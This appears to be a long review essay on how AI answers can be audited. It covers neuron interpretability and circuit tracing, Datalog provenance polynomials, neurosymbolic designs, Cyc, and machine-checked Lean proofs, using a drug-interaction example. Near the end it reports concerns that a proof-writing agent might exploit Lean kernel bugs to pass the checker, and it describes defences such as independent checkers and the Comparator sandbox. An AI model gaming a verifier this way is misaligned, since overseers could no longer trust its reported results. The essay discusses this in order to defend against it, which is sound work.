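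AI agents also ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations from the description undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The agents could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

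The last of these results is impressive, because someone with the wrong idea about a neuron would struggle to beat 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. The 95% is less informative than it looks, because random text is an easy contrast. A neuron for ibuprofen and a neuron for medicines in general would both stand out from random passages, so an auditor would need to try passages about naproxen to tell them apart. The problem is worse for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000 and a judge is right 95% of the time about every kind of passage, the judge will flag about 51 passages per 1,000, only about one of them correctly.

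The 2.9% is an average, so it could hide the loss of rare knowledge. Suppose removing the weak activations cuts the probability of the correct word from 90% to 1%, but only at one token in a million. The average loss would rise by less than 0.00001, even though the model would have lost something a patient needs. The choice of text also matters, because auditors often have to investigate a model that behaved strangely on an unusual input. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks what prompts and documents Goodfire used, and suggests testing the method on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

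### What a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap, who were working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe it as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Roughly, it estimates how a small change at one layer affects what comes later, averaged over many positions in text.

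They used this method to revisit three standard objections to studying neurons:

- A neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. In the cases they sampled, though, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time only about 1% of the time or less.
- Representations seem to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to compare neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.
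- Facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They confirmed that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The last finding weakens the opacity argument's inference that a fact with no single location in the network cannot be read. A fact can be spread across the network and still consist of parts that people can recognise.

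In one of their examples, the negative pole of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic description, based on when the neuron fires, did not mention "John", so the new label is clearly better for explaining why the model wrote it. But the label doesn't show which of the two facts the model was recalling. Finding that out would require looking at what caused the neuron to fire.

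### How many neurons count

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), published at the end of November, was the main reply to Goodfire's sparsity result. It measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep on each token when loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell as models got bigger in all four families of dense models, which have no router and run every neuron on every token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons needed still rose, because the total grew much faster than the share fell.

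| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even if every one of those neurons had a perfect label, nobody could read 286,000 labels for a single token. According to the reply, the original figure also excludes the shared expert, which processes every token and which Goodfire left untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8% in the chosen experts alone. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

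It is also unclear how much of the neurons' apparent selectivity comes from the router. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are less polysemantic than those in dense models, and suggests that people could label a whole expert as one unit, because the router sends it a related set of tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. A neuron may look specialized in medicine because it receives only medical text. The test has not yet covered the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

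Evidence from image models is mixed too. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examined AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found that explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata's view is that architectural problems made older networks messy. That might explain this result, but nobody has shown that it does.

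### Tracing a circuit

An auditor usually wants to know why a model gave one answer instead of another. Far fewer neurons may affect that choice than help the model predict text in general. A circuit is a small set of a network's units, with the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 of them. One task was to make a verb agree with its subject. The model sees "The parents" and should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers measured the preference $m$ as the score for the correct verb minus the score for the incorrect one. For each neuron $v$ they then computed

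$$\text{attribution}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the change in the neuron's activation when "parents" replaces "parent". The derivative estimates how much the preference would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. To get a more reliable estimate, they computed it on a simplified copy of the model, in which they froze the non-linear parts at their values for this input.

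They kept the neurons with the highest attributions and tested them in the original model by setting every other neuron to its average activation. If $m(M)$ is the preference in the whole model, $m(C)$ the preference with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ the preference with every neuron at its average, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

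A perfect circuit scores 1, and the score should be close to 0 when researchers disable the circuit and leave everything else alone. About 200 neurons came close to both targets, as few as the best SAE circuits needed. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the feed-forward network's outputs, which are fewer than the neurons inside it. Using the neurons inside made circuits about 100 times smaller.

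A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might first identify the state as Texas, then answer Austin. In the chat version of the model, Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons for this question. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

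This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step that it doesn't write down. But the question was an easy one, and the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, leaving out 234 others that also had high attributions. A list of neurons also doesn't show how they are connected. For the verb task, it took about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons to reach a faithfulness of over 80%. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they are working on ways to group and describe them automatically.

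### Networks with mostly zero weights

Another way to get smaller circuits is to change how the model trains. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They trained the models on Python code and, for each of 20 simple tasks, used a pruning program to search for the smallest circuit that could do it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training text.

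One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early feed-forward layer produces two signals. The first is positive for either kind of opening mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, which lets it locate the opening mark and copy its type to the last position in the text.

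A circuit for lists gave a stronger test of whether the researchers had understood the model. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and writes two closing brackets instead of one if the average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average, so the model would close a nested list with one bracket too few, and that a stray open bracket in an earlier comment would make it add one too many to a flat list. The model made both mistakes. An auditor would learn more from a description that predicts such errors than from one that only fits answers already seen.

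These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day. Even then, some concepts remained spread over several nodes that also did other things.

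The sparse model could still help researchers understand an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a small sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the "which kind" signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. Gao and colleagues suggest training sparse models to mirror a large model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, instead of all its behaviour.

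### What a readable neuron gives an auditor

Suppose a language model has advised the 70-year-old on warfarin not to take ibuprofen, and researchers use circuit tracing to find 300 neurons behind the advice. Some have labels like "anti-inflammatory drugs" and "bleeding". An auditor could switch off the "anti-inflammatory drugs" group and see whether the advice changes. If it does, the trace is better evidence than an explanation written by the model, because an experiment supports it. But the trace is still made after the fact, since researchers select the neurons and write the labels once the model exists. Gao and colleagues also point out that setting the other units to their averages is not a perfect test of faithfulness.

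The result also depends on the comparison the auditor chooses. The neurons that made the model prefer "no" to "yes" may differ from those that made it warn about ibuprofen but not paracetamol. If the auditor suspects that a brand name in the question influenced the advice, and there is a readable neuron for that brand, they can test whether that neuron affected the answer.

According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term programme of fully decomposing models into interpretable components. It now gives more attention to work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Examples include finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and watching for misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words. A partial reading of a model can help with both. *Returning to the Neuron Basis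 for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that have had further training.

None of these methods identifies the document from which a model learned a fact. Training sets a neuron's weights through many small adjustments, and the finished weights contain no record of which text caused which adjustment. One model might have learned about ibuprofen and warfarin from the NHS, and another from an anonymous forum post. Both could end up with neurons for "anti-inflammatory drugs" and "bleeding", connected in the same way, and an auditor who understood all of those neurons would still not know which model had the better source.

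## The case that explicit facts and rules give an answer a traceable origin

A database can record where each fact came from, because whoever enters a fact can enter its source at the same time. A rule engine can then copy that source into its trace whenever it uses the fact. Training a neural model leaves no such record, and much of the case for hybrid systems starts from this difference.

### What the advocates ask for

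Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, want users to be able to keep asking "Why is that?" until the system reaches first principles or facts that somebody supplied. Every fact and rule along the way should have a known source. They admit that people rarely hold each other to this standard, but people do expect it in science and in decisions about their family's healthcare.

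Lenat led the development of Cyc, a system of hand-written common-sense rules begun in 1984, and Marcus is a prominent critic of language models. In one of their examples, a person watches their daughter take her first step, and a program must work out whether the person is smiling. It has six rules, including "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines facts and rules, two at a time, until it reaches a contradiction. It then rejects the assumption, and the chain of steps serves as the explanation. According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc produces a complete trace of this kind for each argument for or against a conclusion.

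They also argued that the chatbots of 2023 made basic mistakes. ChatGPT told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Models are much better now, but the argument from provenance still holds, because a model can give a correct answer without leaving a record of where it came from.

d'Avila Garcez is interested in what experts can do with a rule once they have it. Given a rule that A implies B, a doctor can ask what would follow if B were false, or what is the smallest change to A that would make B unlikely.

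Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, is more concerned with timing, because an explanation may come too late if a system has already acted on its answer. Yang wants systems to expose checkpoints, intermediate values that people can read without a separate tool and that the rest of the computation depends on. In Yang's example, the checkpoint is the refund amount a customer-service system chooses, which someone can inspect and change before the company pays. Yang thinks interpretability tools can explain a model but can't change its behaviour systematically. Arora and colleagues did change a model's answers by suppressing neurons, but they had to trace the relevant circuit first.

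These arguments all assume that people can attach sources to explicit facts, that an engine applying explicit rules can record its steps, and that a reader can check both. They also assume that if a fact turns out to be wrong, someone can withdraw it and know exactly which answers depend on it.

### Computing where an answer came from

The last premise sounds like the hardest, but database researchers have a precise method for it. It is easiest to see in Datalog, a language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. This small program has a label, or provenance token, beside each line:

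```
anticoagulant(warfarin).                             t1
nsaid(ibuprofen).                                    t2
label_warning(warfarin, ibuprofen).                  t3
bleeding_risk(X, Y) :- anticoagulant(X), nsaid(Y).   r
bleeding_risk(X, Y) :- label_warning(X, Y).          1
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and capital letters stand for any drug. An anticoagulant is a drug that slows clotting. For $t_3$, suppose somebody copied a direct warning about the two drugs from a product label. The last rule treats any such warning as a bleeding risk. This rule has the label 1, which marks anything that doesn't need tracking.

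The program can derive the conclusion about warfarin and ibuprofen in two ways. Each derivation is a proof tree:

```
bleeding_risk(warfarin, ibuprofen)     by r, X = warfarin, Y = ibuprofen
├── anticoagulant(warfarin)            t1
└── nsaid(ibuprofen)                   t2

bleeding_risk(warfarin, ibuprofen)     by the label rule, same X and Y
└── label_warning(warfarin, ibuprofen) t3
```

*Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues, 2022) defines a derivation tree whose leaves are facts from the database. Every other node holds a derived fact, the rule that produced it, and the values that replaced the rule's variables, so a program can recheck each step separately.

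Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, showed how to compress all the trees for a conclusion into one expression, called a provenance polynomial. Multiply the tokens within each tree, then add up the trees:

$$t_1 \cdot t_2 \cdot r + t_3.$$

The product stands for joint use, since the first derivation needs both facts and the rule. The sum stands for alternatives, since either derivation is enough. (Green and colleagues put tokens only on facts. Giving the rule a token as well lets an auditor withdraw it in the same way.)

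To withdraw something, set its token to 0. If pharmacists decide that the rule is too crude, the polynomial becomes

$$t_1 \cdot t_2 \cdot 0 + t_3 = t_3,$$

so the answer stands on the label warning alone. If they withdraw the warning instead, $t_1 \cdot t_2 \cdot r$ remains. If they withdraw both, the result is 0 and the system no longer has any basis for the answer.

A plain list of contributing sources is not enough to show whether an answer still holds when one source is wrong. In one of Green and colleagues' examples, a query returns two rows that both depend on sources $a$ and $b$, so a list would be the same for each. Their polynomials are $2a^2 + ab$ and $2b^2 + ab$, where $2a^2$ means that two derivations each use $a$ twice. If $a$ turns out to be wrong, the first row loses all its derivations, while the second keeps the two that use only $b$.

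The same polynomial can answer other questions. Tannen (2017), in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, gives several ways to evaluate one, and four of them apply neatly here:

| Question | Values for $t_1, t_2, r, t_3$ | Joint use | Alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many derivations are there? | 1, 1, 1, 1 | multiply | add | 2 |
| Does the answer survive without the rule? | yes, yes, no, yes | and | or | yes |
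| How reliable is the best derivation? | 1, 1, 0.8, 0.9 | multiply | take the higher | 0.9 |
| Who may see the answer? | public, public, staff, public | take the stricter | take the looser | public |

Green and colleagues proved that substituting values into the polynomial gives the same result as running the query on those values from the start. This holds for queries without negation, as long as the two operations form a commutative semiring, which means they obey the familiar laws of addition and multiplication, including that multiplying by 0 gives 0, but don't require subtraction. Tannen puts the overhead of keeping provenance in ORCHESTRA, a working system, at about 30%.

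Withdrawing an *answer* is harder than withdrawing a fact. To stop the program from linking warfarin and ibuprofen, an editor has to remove $t_3$ and at least one of $t_1$, $t_2$ and $r$. Removing $t_2$ with $t_3$ would work, but the system would then stop treating ibuprofen as an NSAID and lose every other warning that depends on that fact. *Provenance in ORCHESTRA*, by Green, Karvounarakis and colleagues, describes how a system for biologists who share databases handles this problem. Before the system passes a deletion back to the original source, it uses the provenance to check whether the deletion would also remove facts from other people's databases. If it would, the system leaves the source unchanged and hides the fact only in the database of the person who rejected it. Deleting explicit facts can therefore have side effects too, but a program can list them in advance.

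### What a source record holds

A token such as $t_2$ helps an auditor only if it can be traced to a source. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard is a common format for recording where information came from. It distinguishes entities, such as documents and facts, from the activities that produce them and the agents responsible. For $t_2$, the entity is the triple (ibuprofen, is a, NSAID). A "wasDerivedFrom" link could connect it to a particular version of a page in a drug reference, a "wasGeneratedBy" link to the dated data-entry session, and a "wasAttributedTo" link to the pharmacist who entered the triple.

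Tilwani, Venkataramanan and Sheth (2024), in *Neurosymbolic AI approach to Attribution in Large Language Models*, sketch a diet chatbot that names a source at each step. Asked about potatoes and diabetes, it can go from "vegetable" (US Food and Drug Administration) to "healthy carbohydrate" and then "recommend" (both Mayo Clinic). It can also start from the potato's glycaemic index, a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar, which a database lists as 72, and reach "recommend with caution" (Mayo Clinic). The trace shows that the two paths lead to different advice, but somebody still has to write the rule that decides which path takes priority.

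### Loops and missing facts

When rules refer back to themselves, a fact can have infinitely many proof trees. This happens with the reasonable rule that if X is risky with Y, then Y is risky with X, because applying it twice leads back to the original conclusion. Green and colleagues handle such cases by replacing the polynomial with an infinite series. The series for one fact in their paper begins $s + s^2 + 2s^3 + 5s^4 + 14s^5$.

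An auditor rarely needs every derivation of an answer. If one derivation uses everything another uses, plus something extra, it can't support the answer when the simpler one fails. Tannen therefore applies the rule $a + ab = a$, which drops the longer derivation and always leaves a finite set. *Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* (2025) also needs only finitely many proof trees under this rule.

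Bourgaux and colleagues report that Soufflé, a Datalog engine, stores only derivation trees of minimal depth. Its record therefore omits longer derivations, including those that rest on different sources. An auditor who withdraws a fact used in a stored tree can't tell from the record alone whether the answer would still follow.

Missing facts are a bigger problem for the warfarin case. One premise of HL7's rule is that the patient takes *no* protective drug. If that premise comes from an empty field in the patient's notes, there is no document to cite and no obvious token to set to 0. The closest thing to a source would be a record of when someone last asked the patient about such drugs. Tannen named negative information as an unsolved problem in 2017, and *Data Flow Control* (2026), a paper on safety policies for AI agents, notes that there is still no universally accepted way to write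 provenance polynomials for operations such as difference, which selects the items that are in one table but not in another.

### Joining a network to the symbols

The systems described so far contain no neural network, and few patients could query them in Datalog. There are four main ways to connect a neural network to such a system, and they leave very different records of how an answer was produced.

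A network can translate a question into a query and leave the answer to a solver. For example, someone might ask, "My grandmother is on warfarin. Can she take Nurofen for her knee?" The network has to recognise Nurofen as a brand of ibuprofen and produce the query `bleeding_risk(warfarin, ibuprofen)`. The solver then leaves a trace of the steps it executes. If the network wrote "paracetamol" by mistake, the solver would correctly derive an answer about the wrong drug, but the query is a single short line that a pharmacist can compare with the question.

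Alternatively, a language model can query a knowledge graph and write the answer itself. The operator can log every query and every triple returned, but this log does not show how the model uses the triples to write its answer. The model combines them with knowledge stored in its weights, and it may cite triples that it did not use.

In a third design, the network supplies predicates to a logic program. A predicate is a property or relation that can be true or false, such as "takes warfarin". *Advancing Symbolic Integration in Large Language Models* (Rani, Mishra and Thakker, 2025) describes DeepProbLog, which adds neural networks to a language for reasoning with probabilities. Suppose a network reads a handwritten medication list and assigns a probability of 0.9 that one entry is warfarin and 0.8 that another is ibuprofen. If the two readings are independent, the program computes a probability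 of 0.72 that the patient takes both, and applies the interaction rule with that probability. The trace contains the readings, the rule and the arithmetic. A nurse with the list can correct a reading and run the program again.

This comes closest to what Yang has in mind, though Yang concedes that part of the process stays hidden even here. In NLProlog, Yang's main example, people can read each step of a proof, but the system decides which statements match by comparing embeddings, and that comparison is opaque. According to Marra and colleagues, exact probability calculations of this kind can also require an enormous amount of computation, and some newer methods reduce it by never building the full provenance. Those methods may therefore leave a less complete record of how an answer was reached.

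The remaining option is to use the rules only during training. A simple version adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \lambda\, p_1\, p_2\, (1 - p_3).$$

Here $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the probabilities that the network gives to "takes an anticoagulant", "takes an NSAID" and "is at risk of bleeding". The penalty is largest when $p_1$ and $p_2$ are close to 1 and $p_3$ is close to 0. Logic Tensor Networks build on this idea with more elaborate logic. After training, the network answers from its weights without running any rule, so there is no trace, and it can still break the rule for a patient unlike those in its training data. A training penalty only encourages a model to comply, which Marra and colleagues distinguish from making it comply.

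Kautz's scale, the usual classification of hybrid systems, can mislead an auditor about which systems give traceable answers. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) summarises its six types, which run from ordinary networks to full integration. In Type 3 systems, which Yang prefers, a network and a symbolic component work side by side. Type 5 systems are more integrated, but because they put rules into the loss and the weights, they leave no trace of an answer's origin.

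The cycle that d'Avila Garcez proposes doesn't quite match any of these designs. Researchers train a network, extract rules from it, reason with the rules and put the results back into the network. If the network gives the final answer, a proof from the extracted rules is an after-the-fact trace. The proof describes the network only as well as the rules match the network's behaviour, a property called fidelity. An auditor can check whether the rules and the network agree about a particular patient, but agreement doesn't show that the network reached its answer in the same way. The method also has to work on the models people use, and d'Avila Garcez calls extracting knowledge from large language models "a daunting task, if not impossible".

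### A well-documented fact can be false

A PROV record does not establish that the fact is true. If the pharmacist copied $t_2$ from a page with a mistake in it, an auditor could use the record to find the page but would still have to notice the mistake. Sources also conflict. Green and colleagues built ORCHESTRA because biological databases often contradict each other, which leaves each biologist to decide which to trust.

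Counting sources can mislead too, because a sum counts derivations, which need not be independent pieces of evidence. The polynomial $t_1 \cdot t_2 \cdot r + t_3$ has two terms, but the people who wrote the interaction rule and the people who wrote the label may have relied on the same few case reports. If those reports are wrong, both terms should be removed, but that will happen only if someone gave the reports their own token.

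D'Avila Garcez argues that chains of explicit rules avoid the accumulation of errors that affects neural networks, because each rule applies exactly, however long the chain. Lenat and Marcus warn that a long chain can still go wrong if its rules have exceptions. Cyc's rules mostly hold by default, so its conclusions are strong arguments instead of proofs. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is right only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%. Exact rules prevent small numerical errors from building up, but they don't prevent errors caused by exceptions to the rules.

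Advocates can reply that provenance is meant to help people act once they find a false source, not to guarantee that sources are true. In ORCHESTRA, one biologist can distrust everything that came through a particular rule while another accepts it, and both can apply their policies to the same stored provenance. Lenat and Marcus also want systems to tell people when new information overturns an answer they received earlier. A hospital with provenance records could, in principle, list every patient whose advice depended on a withdrawn rule, but it would have no such list if a language model had given the advice from parametric memory.

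### Too many rules to read

Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The developers of ORCHESTRA similarly found that provenance graphs were often too complex for users to explore, so they wrote a query language, ProQL, that let users ask for only the parts they cared about.

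The advocates' best reply is that someone auditing one answer doesn't need to read the whole rule base. Cyc has tens of millions of assertions, but the trace for an answer contains only those used to reach it. A hundred-step trace is a lot to read, but it has far fewer items than the 286,000 neurons that inneratom-ai found one large model needed for a single token. Cyc can also use templates to turn each step into English that Lenat and Marcus describe as somewhat stilted but readable.

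This explains why the system advised this patient not to take ibuprofen. It is much less helpful to a regulator who wants to know what the system will advise the next thousand patients, because that depends on how all the rules interact, including exceptions that played no part in the first case. Lipton's objection is strong there. The regulator would probably have to test the system on many cases, as with a neural network, although a failed test would at least lead to a rule that someone could read and edit.

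Size also forces compromises in the reasoning engine. A language that can express everything people say is too slow to reason with in general, so most symbolic systems use something simpler, such as triples. A fact like (ibuprofen, is a, NSAID) is easy to write as a triple, but "not unless your doctor has said it is OK" is much harder. Cyc kept the expressive language and added more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. Its general theorem prover remained as a last resort until Lenat's team noticed that more than a million queries in a row had timed out on it and switched it off. An auditor can read any argument Cyc finds, but Cyc may miss a valid argument that exists.

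### The cost of writing knowledge down

This works only if someone has written the knowledge down. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s used if-then rules taken from specialists, and mostly stayed within narrow fields. Cyc was meant to overcome that limit by recording the common sense that specialists take for granted. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gives examples too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

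Much of the work on Cyc consisted of identifying facts that people never state. Cyc's staff read sentences such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asked how a reader knows that the wet head belongs to the horse. The reader knows because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then tried to make each fact as general as possible, in this case "animals have heads", and added that an animal normally has only one head and keeps it for life.

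By the mid-1990s, Cyc contained about a million hand-written axioms. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the people behind it thought it was ready for practical use. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the eventual total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. That is only about seven dollars and eight minutes of work per rule, but no one knew how many rules would be enough. In 1984 Lenat had predicted that Cyc would start learning by itself from ordinary text once it knew enough. Liu's passage in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) says this breakthrough never came. More staff would not have solved the problem, since Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams usually got less done overall.

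Liu concludes that Cyc failed as a route to general intelligence. Marcus had already written in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that Cyc would not be a ready-made replacement for language models, but that machines still needed some way to represent common sense and reason about it. Yang accepts that experts can't build a universal symbolic system by hand, and proposes using data-driven methods to merge the many smaller existing ones.

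Cyc's failure to become generally intelligent may matter less for auditing than it seems. A hospital that wants traceable advice about drug interactions doesn't need a system with common sense. Malone and colleagues wrote down the warfarin rule, and HL7 turned it into software, without first formalising everyday knowledge. The provenance argument is strongest in fields like this, where experts already keep written rules and errors have serious consequences. Even there, the rules have to be kept current. Tilwani and colleagues concede that expert review delays updates to knowledge graphs, and suggest using live data sources until the reviewers catch up, which means relying for a while on facts that no expert has checked.

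Language models could do much of the writing. If a model extracts a triple from a drug label, the record can link the triple to the exact sentence it came from, and a pharmacist can compare the two. At one minute per triple, checking 30 million of them would take about 250 person-years, an eighth of what Cyc took. If the model instead writes the triple from parametric memory, the record can list only the model as the source, and the auditor has to go back to examining the model's weights.

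## The case for checking the output and leaving the network unexplained

An auditor can ignore a model's weights if the model's answer comes with a certificate, which is evidence that a small, trusted program can check. A bad certificate fails the check whether the model reasoned well, guessed or copied. This is the best argument for auditing outputs alone, and it gained a lot of support in 2026, when AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics and supplied proofs that a computer could check.

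### What a certificate is

Suppose a model answers that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97. Finding the factors takes some searching, and can take an enormous amount of computation for a number with hundreds of digits, but checking them takes one multiplication. The auditor has to trust the multiplication program but not the model.

A "no" is often harder to certify than a "yes". A solver is a program that looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. If it finds some, those values are the certificate, because anyone can substitute them and see. If it reports that none exist, it needs a proof of unsatisfiability, which shows that every combination fails. Take a hospital that stocks two painkillers. Write $i$ for "the patient takes ibuprofen", $p$ for "the patient takes paracetamol", $w$ for "the patient takes warfarin" and $a$ for "the patient is allergic to paracetamol".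 The conditions are

$$i \lor p, \qquad w, \qquad \lnot w \lor \lnot i, \qquad a, \qquad \lnot a \lor \lnot p.$$

The patient needs a painkiller, takes warfarin and so can't have ibuprofen, and has an allergy that rules out paracetamol. The proof repeatedly takes two conditions that disagree about one letter, drops that letter and keeps whatever is left:

1. $w$ and $\lnot w \lor \lnot i$ give $\lnot i$.
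2. $\lnot i$ and $i \lor p$ give $p$.
3. $p$ and $\lnot a \lor \lnot p$ give $\lnot a$.
4. $\lnot a$ contradicts $a$.

The solver may be a large, buggy program, but the checker needs only this one rule. The auditor has to trust the checker and the five conditions. If a nurse recorded the allergy by mistake, the proof is still valid even though the patient could have had paracetamol.

Mathematicians use a richer version of the same arrangement. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. People and AI models can write a proof by any method, but Lean accepts it only if it passes a check by a small component called the kernel.

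The kernel can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of kernel bugs in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some Lean users worried that an agent asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead, although Breitner had not seen one do so unless somebody asked it to. The usual protection is to export the proof and run it through several checkers that different people wrote, since a false proof would have to get past all of them. Breitner also created con-leche, a checker with a proof of its own correctness.

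A dishonest file could also prove a different theorem from the one the auditor has in mind. Reservoir's *Comparator* documents a tool that guards against this. The auditor supplies a "challenge" file that states the theorem and leaves a gap for the proof, and the other party supplies a "solution" file. The tool builds both in a sandbox, confirms that every definition behind the statement is the same in each, checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and replays it through the kernel. The auditor must trust the challenge file and everything it imports, the sandbox, the computer and the kernel, but does not need to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

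### The proofs of 2026

On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that for every viscosity $\nu > 0$ there is a smooth force $f$, and a flow with velocity $u$ and pressure $p$, such that

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u - \nu\Delta u + \nabla p = f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0, \qquad u(\cdot,0)=0,$$

$$\sup_{t<1}\lVert u(t)\rVert_{L^2} < \infty, \qquad \limsup_{t\to 1}\lVert u(t)\rVert_{L^\infty} = \infty.$$

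The fluid starts at rest and its energy stays bounded, but its top speed grows without limit as time approaches 1. This solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. The agents generated around 130 billion tokens, which would take someone more than 800 years to read at 300 tokens a minute without a break. An auditor can instead compile the proof from the code in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* and test it with Comparator. The code covers two of the official versions of the problem, one for fluid filling all of space and one for fluid in a repeating box.

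On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard method of approximation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness". Because the proof has a Lean certificate, an expert could know that the theorem was true before anyone understood the argument or the network that produced it.

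*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted complete certificates for only 42% of the results in the release, and found that OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, adds that the retracted papers had no Lean code. This is weak evidence for Lean, because Buzzard attributes the retractions to a sign error and more than half of all the papers had no Lean code, so it could easily have happened by chance.

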